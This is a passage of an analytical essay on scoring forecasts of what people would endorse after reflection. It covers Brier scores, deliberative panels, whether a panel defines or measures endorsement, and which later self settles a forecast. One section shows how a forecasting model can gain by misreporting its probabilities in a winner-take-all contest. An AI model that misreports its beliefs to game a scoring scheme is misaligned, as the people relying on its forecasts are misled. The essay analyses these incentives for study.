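# Scoring predictions of reflective endorsement that may never resolve

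## Forecasts of what people would endorse after reflection, and how forecasts are scored

A forecast of reflective endorsement gives the probability that a person or group would approve of something after a specified process of learning about it, thinking it over and discussing it. An opinion poll, by contrast, records what people think now. The forecast is usually about a value question, such as what is worth wanting, permitting or doing, rather than what will happen. Doctors make such forecasts when they guess what an unconscious patient would want, and language models increasingly make them too.

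Forecasters normally earn trust when someone scores their probabilities against what happened. This is hard to do for forecasts of what people would endorse after reflection, because most of those reflections never take place.

### Why anyone wants such forecasts

AI systems that act on people's behalf cannot avoid value questions. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Leike (2023) gave two examples from chatbots at the time, which had to decide whether to refuse a racist joke and what to reply when someone asks about abortion. He expected harder questions later, such as which research to pursue and which drugs are safe to approve. A survey of the people affected would collect only their current opinions, and on many of these questions people have no settled opinion or hold one they would change after an afternoon spent learning the facts. A system meant to serve people's considered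 values therefore has to predict judgments they have not yet formed.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, wanted to predict judgments that people reach slowly, through analysis, research and discussion with collaborators, such as when they give medical advice or judge a criminal trial. Their code release, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, illustrates the problem with a headline about a city council that impeaches its mayor. A reader can guess in a second whether the headline is true, but being sure takes research. The researchers hoped a fast system could learn to predict the slow judgment from signals that are easy to collect, such as the quick guess. Ought, a research organisation that worked on the project, wanted systems that predict human preferences after deliberation. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans sketched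 a use for such systems in an agent that takes whichever action would earn the highest approval after slow judgment.

Unlike a fact that can be looked up, people's reflective verdict on a value question exists only if somebody organises the reflection. One well-developed way to do that is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised at Stanford in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes how organisers poll a random, representative sample of citizens, give them vetted and balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. The aim is to learn what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider the issue properly.

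Suppose a language model gives a 0.7 probability that a randomly drawn panel of a city's residents, after two weekends of briefing and discussion, would endorse considering the suffering of farmed fish when the city buys food. The panel endorses a proposal if a majority votes for it. The briefing, discussion and vote make up the resolution procedure, the stated steps that produce an answer. The result of the vote is the resolution, which settles the answer. The model makes 1,000 such forecasts, on topics from school meals to cemetery rules, and the city can afford 20 panels.

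### The Brier score

If a panel does judge the proposal, the forecast's Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the probability the model reported and y is 1 if the panel endorses the proposal and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the panel endorses the proposal and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Now suppose the forecaster really believes 0.7 and wonders whether some other number would score better. The expected score for reporting p is

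0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is q itself. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 by reporting 0.7, 0.22 by reporting 0.6 or 0.8, 0.25 by reporting 0.5 or 0.9, and 0.30 by reporting 1. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report their real probability.

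It is easy to choose a scoring rule that isn't proper. If the city scored by the plain distance between p and y, the expected score would be 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so the forecaster would do best by claiming a certainty they don't have. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster leaned the right way, scores forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 the same. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends it only as a sanity check, never as the main measure.

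They are also wary of calibration, the test of whether things called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In their example, a hundred cardinals enter a conclave. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who is more likely to be chosen. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom becomes pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecast is worse calibrated but far more useful. The second forecaster correctly gets the better (lower) Brier score, about 0.0085 per cardinal compared with 0.0099 for the first.

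A Brier score means little on its own. Someone who always reports the correct base rate b expects a score of b(1 − b), so a low average can come from skill or from easy questions. A proper score also rewards accurate forecasts of the recorded outcome, even when the record is wrong. If a clerk writes down the wrong verdict one time in twenty, someone who believes the probability of endorsement is 0.7 should report 0.68, because that is the chance that the record will read "endorsed". Paleka and colleagues cite a similar error rate, 1–5%, for one set of questions that an automated search system resolved. On a value question, the gap between the recorded verdict and what the city wanted to know could be much larger than a clerical error.

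### Three strengths of guarantee

Properness is a fact about one forecaster facing one outcome. With several forecasters, what matters is how the city turns scores into rewards.

Suppose the city pays several models, each according to its own Brier score against the panel's vote. Other models' reports don't affect a model's payment, so honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a model whatever the others do. A proper scoring rule does not guarantee this by itself. Suppose the city instead gives a single contract to the model with the best average score over its 20 panels, and each panel independently has a 0.7 chance of endorsing. A model that always reports 0.9 has a worse expected average than an honest one, but it beats the honest one whenever 17 or more panels endorse, which happens about one time in nine. Against thirty honest rivals who all report 0.7, that is a better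 chance of winning than the one in 31 it would have if it also reported 0.7 and the tie were broken by lot.

Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest who did play this way, deliberately choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the chance that each answer was right. The gamble improves further when outcomes are correlated, as they would be if the results of half the city's panels depended on how much residents care about animals.

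A weaker guarantee is the truthful equilibrium, in which honesty is best for each participant provided that the others are honest. Designers usually fall back on it when there is no verdict to score against and the city has to pay each model by how its report relates to the other models' reports, an approach called peer prediction. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms and advises against them wherever verification is possible, because an equilibrium is less robust than a dominant strategy. In a crude version, the city fines two models according to the squared gap between their reports. If both believe 0.7, and each knows that the other does, honest reporting is an equilibrium, since a model that expects the other to report 0.7 minimises its fine by reporting 0.7 too. But two reports of 0.5 or two reports of 1 are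 also equilibria, and they carry the same fine of zero as the honest pair.

### Four ways resolution fails

The Brier calculation assumed that there is an outcome y, that y is observed while the forecaster still cares, that it is observed whatever anyone decides based on the forecast, and that the probability that y equals 1 does not depend on p. Each of these assumptions is less secure for questions about values.

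Most such forecasts never resolve. The city will convene 20 panels and leave 980 forecasts unresolved, though it may well act on them. Auditing a random few with real panels is an obvious remedy, except for questions about what residents would endorse if they knew everything relevant, since no such panel could be convened at any budget.

A resolution can also come too late. "Residents fifty years from now will approve of this" has an answer in principle, but at a discount rate of 5% a year, a payment due in fifty years is worth less than a tenth of its face value today. An honest report is still the forecaster's best option, but if forecasting takes effort, she has little reason to work out what that report should be. Lehmann also describes a worse case, in which the outcome being forecast prevents the payment. If an employer asks an analyst for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt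 next quarter, and will pay her only afterwards, she does best by answering zero, because she collects only if the firm survives.

In other cases, people judge only the option the city chose. Suppose the city wants to know what residents would think of a purchasing policy after living with it for a year. It adopts one of two candidate policies, and nobody ever learns what residents would have thought of the other. Lehmann gives the example of an expert adviser whose claims about the rejected policy nobody can check. Prediction markets have the same problem because, as Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they can pay out only on observable events. Besides the missing data, there is an incentive problem, because a forecaster that influences the choice also influences which of its forecasts the city will score.

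Lastly, publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Such a forecast is called performative. A panellist who reads that a respected model gives endorsement a probability of 0.7 may take this as a hint about what sensible neighbours conclude. If publication raises the chance to 0.8, the forecast is no longer accurate. People can certainly change their minds after talking with models. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned most of them to discuss policy proposals with one of six language models. About 44% of those who did so said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. But a ten-minute conversation is a much stronger influence than a printed number, so the experiment doesn't show how much a published probability would sway a panel.

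### A forecast of a verdict is not an opinion

The forecasts discussed so far predict somebody else's verdict, which is different from reporting one's own opinion. The two are easy to confuse because "the panel would endorse this" and "this is right" sound so alike in conversation. A resident can, without contradiction, believe that fish suffering matters a great deal and expect the panel to vote the proposal down.

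The difference matters for scoring because a forecast can be checked against the panel's vote, while a resident's opinion can't be checked against anything outside the resident. Lehmann discusses similar cases, in which only the reporter can observe the information, such as which side effects the subjects of a drug trial felt. If the city pays people by their Brier score against the panel, it learns how they expect the panel to vote, but nothing reliable about what they themselves think of fish. Forecasters can reasonably use their own reaction to the briefing as evidence of how others will react, but it is a problem if they do this without noticing and report their own view as a probability.

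### What the AI forecasting record covers

On questions that do resolve, AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest round of a tournament series on the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which bots compete against professional forecasters. The team of ten professionals led the team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). The lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

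The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports a similar result on a different benchmark. Its human baseline dates from 2024 and comes from forecasters with outstanding track records. *The copier line*, a critique from August 2026, disputes how much independent forecasting that benchmark shows. Of 527 forecasters on it, 442 scored worse than the market price they could see, and none demonstrably beat that price. The objection applies less to the Metaculus tournaments, because the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, at least in the spring round.

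Even if we grant the parity, it applies to questions that have a deadline and a public source, and whose answers don't depend on anyone's reflection. According to Metaculus, typical questions from the spring round were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before mid-March. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company with its own forecasting clients to keep, criticizes ForecastBench for asking whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Builders can also tune a system on the many past outcomes of such questions. A forecast about a panel is usually conditional, such as "if the city convened these residents, they would vote yes." Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary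 ones. Researchers there expect gradual improvement and are working on a new benchmark.

The evidence closest to the city's problem is discouraging. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) simulated a 2017 deliberative poll in which South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they built 498 agents from real respondents' survey records. The agents gave an opinion, read summaries of both sides, debated in groups of six and gave an opinion again. Among real panellists who took a side, support for resuming rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after the study materials and was 59.2% after the final three-day session. In the simulated panels, initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%, and all six panels finished with a majority for halting. Agents that never saw each other's arguments finished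 within 9 points of those that did.

In a companion experiment on other policy questions, Jang and colleagues started some rooms of agents all on one side, some all on the other, and some evenly split. On six of the seven questions, the rooms ended close together whatever their starting split. The final positions therefore seem to reflect a model's own leaning more than a prediction of anyone else's.

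Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, compared five models with the 526 participants in America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in the United States in 2019. The participants' hostility to the opposing party fell by 0.21 on a scale of 0 to 10. The personas that GPT-5.1 played became more hostile, by 0.50. With three other models, the personas' hostility fell five to seven times as much as the participants' did, and with the fifth it hardly changed. The comparison is not quite equal, because the participants also deliberated together while the models only read a briefing. These models are also old by now, but Jang and colleagues used much newer ones and the results were no better.

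Both studies tested simulation, in which the models played the panellists and the researchers counted the votes. Forecasts made this way have been poor so far. The city could also ask a model directly for the probability that a panel would endorse the fish proposal, but neither study measured how accurate that probability would be. All six of Jang and colleagues' models correctly named the Korean panel's recommendation when asked without a persona, but the panel reported in 2017 and the models had presumably read about it. A fair test needs new panels, whose verdicts no model could have seen, and the city has money for 20.

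## Does the resolution procedure define reflective endorsement or measure it?

Suppose the city assigns two of its 20 panels to the fish proposal. Each panel has 25 randomly chosen residents, and both get the same briefing, hear the same experts and meet for the same two weekends. The first panel endorses the proposal and the second rejects it. Would the city's residents endorse the proposal on reflection?

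If the procedure defines reflective endorsement, the panel's vote makes it true that the proposal has residents' reflective endorsement, much as the count in an election makes somebody the winner. If the procedure measures reflective endorsement, the vote is evidence about a fact that already held before the panel met, and the panel can get it wrong.

Plato's *Euthyphro* contains the classic version of this contrast. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. The philosopher Katja Maria Vogt puts the puzzle in modern terms, asking whether value is independent of attitudes or whether attitudes confer it. In the city's case, on the measuring reading, a good panel votes yes because residents would endorse the proposal on reflection. On the defining reading, residents count as endorsing it on reflection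 because the panel voted yes. If panels never erred, the two readings would give the same result for every proposal but would still differ on which fact explains the other.

If the procedure defines reflective endorsement, the recorded result can be wrong only when someone fails to follow the procedure, such as when a clerk miscounts the votes or the organisers skip a session.

### A trial or a fair bet

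The political philosopher John Rawls drew a similar distinction about justice. In a criminal trial, there is a fact about whether the defendant committed the offence, and a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. Rawls classed trials as imperfect procedural justice, because we have an independent standard for the right result but no procedure that is sure to reach it. (In perfect procedural justice, which is rare, we have both. If whoever cuts a cake must take the last slice, the slices will come out equal.) He classed a series of fair bets as pure procedural justice, because there is no independent standard for how much money each gambler should end up with. If the bets are fair and everyone enters them freely, whatever distribution results is fair too.

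There is a decent case for the defining reading, which treats a panel like a fair bet. Residents disagree about fish, and they would probably disagree just as much about any independent standard for judging the panel. They may still agree that a random draw, a balanced briefing and a majority vote are fair. The city can then act on the panel's answer without first settling the underlying moral questions.

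Rawls added, though, that fair bets justify a distribution of money only if people actually made them. Almost any distribution could have resulted from fair bets, so that possibility alone doesn't justify it. By the same logic, a panel that never meets confers no endorsement. If the city convenes 20 panels, the proposals in the other 980 forecasts neither have residents' reflective endorsement nor lack it. A model can only estimate the chance that a panel would have conferred it, though that may be well worth knowing.

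### Operations and constructs

Scientists have had the same argument about measurement. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. The existing gauges broke down, so he had to devise new ones, and he began to worry about using concepts where no instrument could measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces how he came to write, in 1927, that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, length is whatever the steps for measuring length produce.

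Defining reflective endorsement by the procedure is attractive for scoring forecasts, because forecasters know exactly what they are predicting and nobody can dispute a resolution by appealing to what residents really think. But it also makes the procedure immune to criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates an objection from Donald Gillies, a philosopher of science, that if a method defines its concept, the method is automatically valid and there is no point in asking whether it is any good. If the city adopted a procedure in which a fish wholesaler wrote the briefing, nobody could fault the resulting verdict on the strict defining reading.

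Bridgman also held that different sets of operations define different concepts. On this view, moving a panel from a town hall to an online meeting, or adding a third weekend, would change what it determines. He allowed scientists to keep a single name when two methods gave the same numbers across their shared range, but only as a practical convenience. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel objected that this would multiply concepts endlessly. By 1938, Bridgman had conceded that his slogan went too far when people took it out of context.

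Psychologists needed a different approach because many of the things they wanted to measure had no agreed standard. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweating, that correlation is enough. If the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, more evidence is needed. In their example, the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45), with how far painful electric shocks disrupt students' thinking (0.55) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68). They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which makes it fairly safe to reject the idea that the test measures academic ambition. Together, these results support the anxiety interpretation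 over others, although none of them is a standard for judging whether the test's scores are correct. If predictions based on that interpretation failed repeatedly, it would have to be rejected.

This is the best model for the measuring reading because it shows how a panel could be wrong, and how people could discover the error without already knowing the right answer. It requires people to mean roughly the same thing by the word. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one person uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness can convince the first that it doesn't. Residents could likewise disagree about whether "on reflection" means knowing the facts about fish or also having watched a trawler unload.

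### What a panel could be measuring

A thermometer measures temperature. It's less obvious what a panel would measure, and the answer affects what counts as an error.

The most ambitious candidate is a moral fact. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) defines realism as the view that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. If the city wants to know whether fish suffering matters in this sense, a panel can get it wrong, and so can every resident after a lifetime of thought. "Residents would endorse this on reflection" and "this is right" are then separate claims, because a panel could be accurate about what residents would endorse even if the residents were wrong about what is right.

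In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed an ideal-observer theory, on which calling an act right means that any ideal observer, who among other things knows all the non-ethical facts, would react to it in a certain way. Later philosophers proposed other idealized standards. David Lewis appealed to what we would be disposed to value if we imagined it as fully as possible, Peter Railton to what a fully informed version of a person would want that person to want, and Michael Smith to what we would all desire if we were fully rational. Jason Kawall stresses that on ideal-observer theories acts are right because the observer approves of them, so the observer does more than detect rightness.

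In an ideal observer theory, the ideal observer's approval defines reflective endorsement. But 25 residents with a briefing pack are not ideal observers, so their vote is at best evidence of what one would approve of. Anyone who holds such a theory should treat a real panel as a measuring instrument.

Something similar happens with constructivism, the view that, as Schwartz and Velasco (2019) summarise it, our practical commitments as agents make normative claims true. Constructivists are often described as saying that a procedure produces the right answer. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, rejects that description as inadequate and appeals to the practical standpoint instead. On her version, what matters is what follows from the values a person already holds. Residents can misjudge what follows from their own values. Someone who thinks needless cruelty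 is wrong, and who would count the way a trawler's catch dies as needless cruelty, may still vote no because he was bored by the second weekend and wanted to go home.

A more modest possibility is that the procedure measures the share of all residents who would vote yes if they all went through it. That share can be defined without philosophy, and a panel of 25 is a small sample for estimating it.

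### The split, with numbers

Small panels often disagree with one another. If 55% of residents would vote yes after the procedure, and panellists vote independently, a panel of 25 endorses the proposal about 69% of the time. Discussion makes members of the same panel vote more alike, so real panels would probably differ from one another even more. If the chance of endorsement is 0.7, as in the model's forecast, two panels reach different verdicts with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%.

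If the procedure defines reflective endorsement, neither panel made a mistake. The first conferred endorsement and the second withheld it, so there is no single answer unless the city adds a rule, such as counting only the earlier panel's vote. The city could instead define reflective endorsement as the probability that a panel endorses. The answer is then 0.7, and the two votes are random draws with that probability.

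If the procedure measures reflective endorsement, at least one panel was wrong. Only one was wrong if residents' considered view is a definite yes or no, but both were wrong if residents' values leave the question open, because each panel gave a definite answer.

The split itself doesn't favour either reading, but a longer run of pairs can help distinguish two forecasters whom a single panel can't. One might report 0.7 because she thinks each panel independently has a 70% chance of endorsing the proposal. Another might report 0.7 because he is 70% sure that residents lean so clearly towards yes that every panel would endorse it, and 30% sure that every panel would reject it. Their expected Brier scores on one panel are identical. With two panels, she expects a split 42% of the time and he expects none. If the city used its 20 panels to put ten such questions to two panels each, she would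 expect about four splits. If she were right, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.4%.

### Whether to predict the panel's bias

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that residents would endorse the fish proposal if they thought it through properly. She also knows that panels lean towards leaving things as they are. They approve 80% of the proposals that residents would properly endorse, and 10% of those they wouldn't. The chance that a panel votes yes is therefore

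0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

If the city scores her against the panel, she should report 0.73. Reporting 0.9 would add (0.9 − 0.73)², about 0.029, to her expected Brier score. Reporting the lower number is honest because the question was how the panel would vote, whatever its reasons.

Her best report is the same on either reading, but the city may use it differently. On the defining reading, 0.73 is the final answer, and the lean towards the status quo is part of what residents endorse under this procedure. On the measuring reading, the city would like to correct for that bias, which it could do by calculating (0.73 − 0.1) ÷ (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.9. However, the 80% and 10% are hard to learn. Courts find out a little about their error rate when DNA evidence clears a prisoner, but nobody has an equivalent for panels on value questions, so a corrected forecast would rest on a guess about how often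 panels go wrong.

On the defining reading, the city changes the question if it averages several panels to get around this. If each panel independently endorses the proposal with probability 0.7, the majority of five endorses it with probability 0.84, so a forecaster who kept 0.7 from the single-panel question would lose points.

If the procedure measures reflective endorsement, the extra panels reduce only the error that varies from panel to panel, such as an unlucky draw of residents or one very persuasive member. Suppose every panel reads a briefing that leaves out what the policy would cost, and this omission leads 70% of panels to the wrong verdict. The majority of five panels would then be wrong 84% of the time, so the city would pay for four more panels and become more confident in a verdict that is more likely to be wrong.

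### What would count as evidence

The obvious first test is to repeat the procedure with identical panels. If they reach different verdicts, a single verdict gives the city little evidence of any stable fact. But agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. The simulated citizens that Jang and colleagues built usually ended with similar views regardless of where they started, apparently because of a bias in the language model used to simulate them. Human panels that share a briefing and a team of moderators could also agree because of that shared influence.

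Changing something that shouldn't matter is more informative. The city could have half its panels hear the fish biologists first and the school caterers last, and reverse the order for the rest. Cronbach and Meehl argue that if a passing influence can greatly change people's test scores, there are definite limits on reading a score as a person's typical behaviour. Likewise, if panels side with whoever spoke last, their votes are poor evidence of residents' lasting views.

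But stability isn't always good. Cronbach and Meehl say that whether it is encouraging depends on the theory of what the test measures. A panel that ignored a strong new study of pain in fish would give stable but useless verdicts. Cronbach and Meehl also cite a distinction the psychologist Harold Gulliksen made about coaching. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their test scores, it is right that the scores rose. If only the scores rise, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. The city could run a similar check by asking panellists about a different purchase six months later, to see whether they still hold their new view. If the change of mind lasts only through the second weekend, the panel setting probably caused it.

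The strongest evidence would come from procedures with different weaknesses. The city might compare its panels with long private interviews, which have no group pressure, and with the views of residents who have already lived under such a policy elsewhere. If all three favour the fish proposal, one briefing or one loud panellist is unlikely to explain the result. Transcripts can also show whether panellists understood the proposal. If a panel rejected it because half the members misunderstood what it would ban, that verdict should count for less, just as a wrong answer on a mathematics test is weaker evidence of poor mathematics when the pupil misread the question.

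A city with 20 panels can't do all of this for even a handful of proposals. It could test the procedure on a few, but it would have to assume that the results carry over to the others, even between value questions as different as school meals and cemetery rules.

### Values that reflection leaves open

All these checks assume that there may be a stable answer to find. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's best guess about ethics was once something like an ideal-observer theory, in which what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. He came to doubt that the theory could supply a stable answer, because he found no good way to choose which idealisation to use.

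One option is to give the person full information. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with light bouncing off tiny, mirror-like machines for a purpose ordinary Joe can't grasp. Galaxy Joe says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. He may have seen something precious, or his judgment may have gone badly wrong. We can't check his judgment against an independent truth, because on this theory his judgment is supposed to determine what is true. Full information also doesn't settle how to weigh one value against another, which was the original difficulty.

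The person's own attitudes could pick the procedure instead. But people are torn about how they ought to reflect, just as they are torn about fish, and if their current preferences fix the procedure, those preferences can never turn out to be mistaken. Asking what procedure they would choose after idealisation is circular, because idealising them already requires a procedure. Sufficiently thorough brainwashing would also pass this test, since its victim would endorse it afterwards.

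Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her can predict with near certainty what she would endorse after reading it. But that prediction doesn't tell her whether to read it, or whether her later self would understand things better than she does now. Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are candidate advisers, and that each person still has to choose how far to defer to them.

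He still thinks some questions about what he would endorse have answers. Different idealisations may converge, and even if they don't, hardly any plausible version of him would devote itself to eating bricks. This suggests that there is a fact for a panel to measure where a wide range of reasonable procedures would give the same answer, and perhaps not elsewhere.

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor calls the cases outside that limit under-defined values. A person has under-defined values if, given everything there is to know about them, there is no uniquely correct way to say what they value. Gloor imagines a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent AI adviser, where people could run experiments on copies of themselves. For instance, one copy might read the philosopher Peter Singer before a certain blog, and another might read him after it. If small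 changes like this led the copies to confidently adopt very different values, the original person's values would be under-defined.

Gloor thinks that people partly discover and partly create their considered values, and that setting up the reflection already takes value judgments. In the imagined retreat, for example, the outside world is on pause. With no poor people to help and no factory farms to close, the retreat lacks the urgency that leads some people to build their lives around a cause. Somebody has to decide whether that urgency distorts people's values or should count. The city makes a similar, smaller decision when it puts its panel in a quiet hotel, far from both the fish market and the school kitchen.

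A moral realist can reply that diverging runs show only that people reflect badly, just as two laboratories can measure different values for a constant that has only one. Street argues against realism partly on the grounds that non-rational causes, including evolution, shaped our evaluative judgments. In defence of realism, *A Normative Approach to Moral Realism* responds that Street misrepresents the sceptical challenge and fails to rule out a rational basis for moral truth. Gloor, who thinks realism is probably false, grants that what look like separate hills could be the foothills of one mountain we haven't recognised.

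When laboratories disagree, they have ways to find out which of them made a mistake. The realist reply includes no such method for the city's two panels. Even if the realist is right that there is a single correct answer, it is of little use for scoring if nobody can find it.

### Fixing the procedure and revising it

On a middle view, the city stipulates a procedure and scores forecasts against it, but stays willing to change the procedure. Later operationist psychologists worked in roughly this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treated operational definitions as provisional tools, not as the full meaning of a concept.

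The history of temperature is an encouraging precedent. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, people first relied on touch and valued the mercury column because it roughly agreed with what felt hot. The thermometer then proved more consistent than touch. Observers agreed on its readings, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually physicists developed a theory of why mercury expands. Touch, the original standard, became peripheral, and nobody now uses it to correct a thermometer.

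Their other example is Alfred Binet's intelligence test, which psychologists first valued because it tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists trusted the score and looked for whatever had distorted the teachers' judgment. That may have been justified. But a city could gradually come to treat its panels the same way, explaining away every resident's objection to a verdict, without any of the kind of evidence that gave people reason to trust the thermometer.

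For forecasts, the middle view works only if each question names the version of the procedure that will resolve it. Suppose the city discovers that its panels favour the last speaker and starts to alternate the speaking order. Forecasts collected under the old rules should still resolve under them. Otherwise forecasters have to predict the city's future amendments as well as the panel's vote, and officials who dislike a likely verdict have a reason to amend the rules before it arrives.

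The city can be more flexible between rounds. Carlsmith observes that people sometimes reject a method of reflection because it would make them give up something they cherish, and that this can be reasonable. A surprising verdict is therefore a fair reason to re-examine the briefing, but a poor reason to rescore the forecasters. The city can improve the procedure without knowing what a perfect panel would decide about fish. It only has to judge that one version is better than another, and it can often do that with the evidence it has, such as a pattern of the last speaker winning.

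## Whose later judgment settles the forecast

A forecasting question about one person has to specify which version of that person is the judge, as well as the procedure. The person before a decision, the person after it, and the person they would have become by deciding the other way can all disagree.

Suppose Ines is thinking of adopting a child. She now prefers the life she has, with time for her friends and money for the causes she supports. She also knows that many parents who once felt the same way wouldn't go back to life without children. A model gives a 0.8 probability that Ines would endorse adopting on reflection.

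If Ines adopts and five years later calls it the right choice, the forecast's Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Suppose instead that she declines, and five years later she has learned as much about adoption as anyone can from books, statistics and friends with children, and thinks adopting would have been a mistake for her. If that judgment settles the forecast, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, sixteen times worse.

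A careful forecaster might anticipate this. Suppose he gives a 0.95 chance that the Ines who adopts would endorse adopting, and a 0.10 chance that the Ines who declines would. He should then report 0.8 only if he is about 82% sure that the Ines who adopts will be the judge, because 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.10 is about 0.8. Much of the 0.8 is therefore a guess about which Ines the question's terms make the judge, and anyone who reads it as a fact about Ines will be misled.

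The judge could also be Ines today, an idealized adviser, a panel of other people, or a simulation of Ines.

### What Ines can't know beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul made choices like this one famous in a 2014 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes such an experience as one that teaches a person what something is like, which she couldn't have learned without it, and changes her core preferences and goals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's smaller example of the durian, a fruit that people either love or despise. Someone who has only heard that it smells of dead rats doesn't know how it tastes or how much they would value the taste.

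Paul's argument about a choice like Ines's goes roughly as follows.

1. On the usual picture of rational choice, Ines imagines what each future would be like for her, gives each a value, and picks the one with the best prospects.
2. She can't know what being a parent would be like for her until she is one.
3. She therefore can't give that future a value in the way the usual picture requires.
4. Parenthood would also change what she values, so even with a perfect preview she wouldn't know whether to value it by her present preferences or her later ones.
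5. So she can't make this choice rationally in the usual way.

Ines could respond to the third step by looking up how other adoptive parents feel. Paul objects that someone who picked her life from a table of averages would not be choosing authentically. Even if that is right, a forecaster only has to know how often people like Ines endorse parenthood afterwards, not what it feels like. The second and third steps give a reason to doubt Ines's judgment today, because she lacks information that matters. The fourth step is a harder problem for the forecaster, because it concerns which verdict he should predict.

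### The person afterwards

Ines after adopting has obvious qualifications for settling the forecast. She knows what the life is like, it is her life, and someone can ask her.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein relied on this kind of judge to decide when a government may "nudge" people, meaning steer their choices without removing options. In Pettigrew's paraphrase of their test in *Nudging for changing selves* (2023), a nudge is legitimate if the person would assent to it afterwards, given time, all the relevant evidence and freedom from irrational ways of thinking. Paul and Sunstein later raised a problem. Suppose the government nudges a contentedly childless man into adopting, and he bonds with the child as expected. He is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, but only because it changed the values by which he judges it.

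Another of Pettigrew's cases, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, is more troubling. Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk. But if she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish for a different one. She can truthfully say "I'll be glad I did it", but that is a bad reason for not waiting.

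A person can also come to regret whichever option she chooses. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards above what the novel achieves, so she would regret it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. A forecaster could predict with near certainty that Deborah will later endorse whichever choice she makes and that Cheragh won't, and score very well without helping either woman choose.

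The political theorist Jon Elster wrote about preferences that adapt to what people can get, like those of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. People's later contentment may therefore show only that they have adjusted, and a government could earn approval by abolishing an option and waiting. This casts doubt on the judgment of both later Ineses, since the one who adopted may have adjusted to parenthood and the one who declined may have talked herself out of wanting a child.

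### The person beforehand

The judge could instead be Ines today, once she has heard how adopting would change her. The choice hasn't yet affected her values, so nobody can win her approval by changing her first.

Derek Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman shows the appeal of this judge. The nobleman, a young socialist, will inherit large estates in several years and means to give them to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as a corrupted later self. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document, and the question is whether she should agree.

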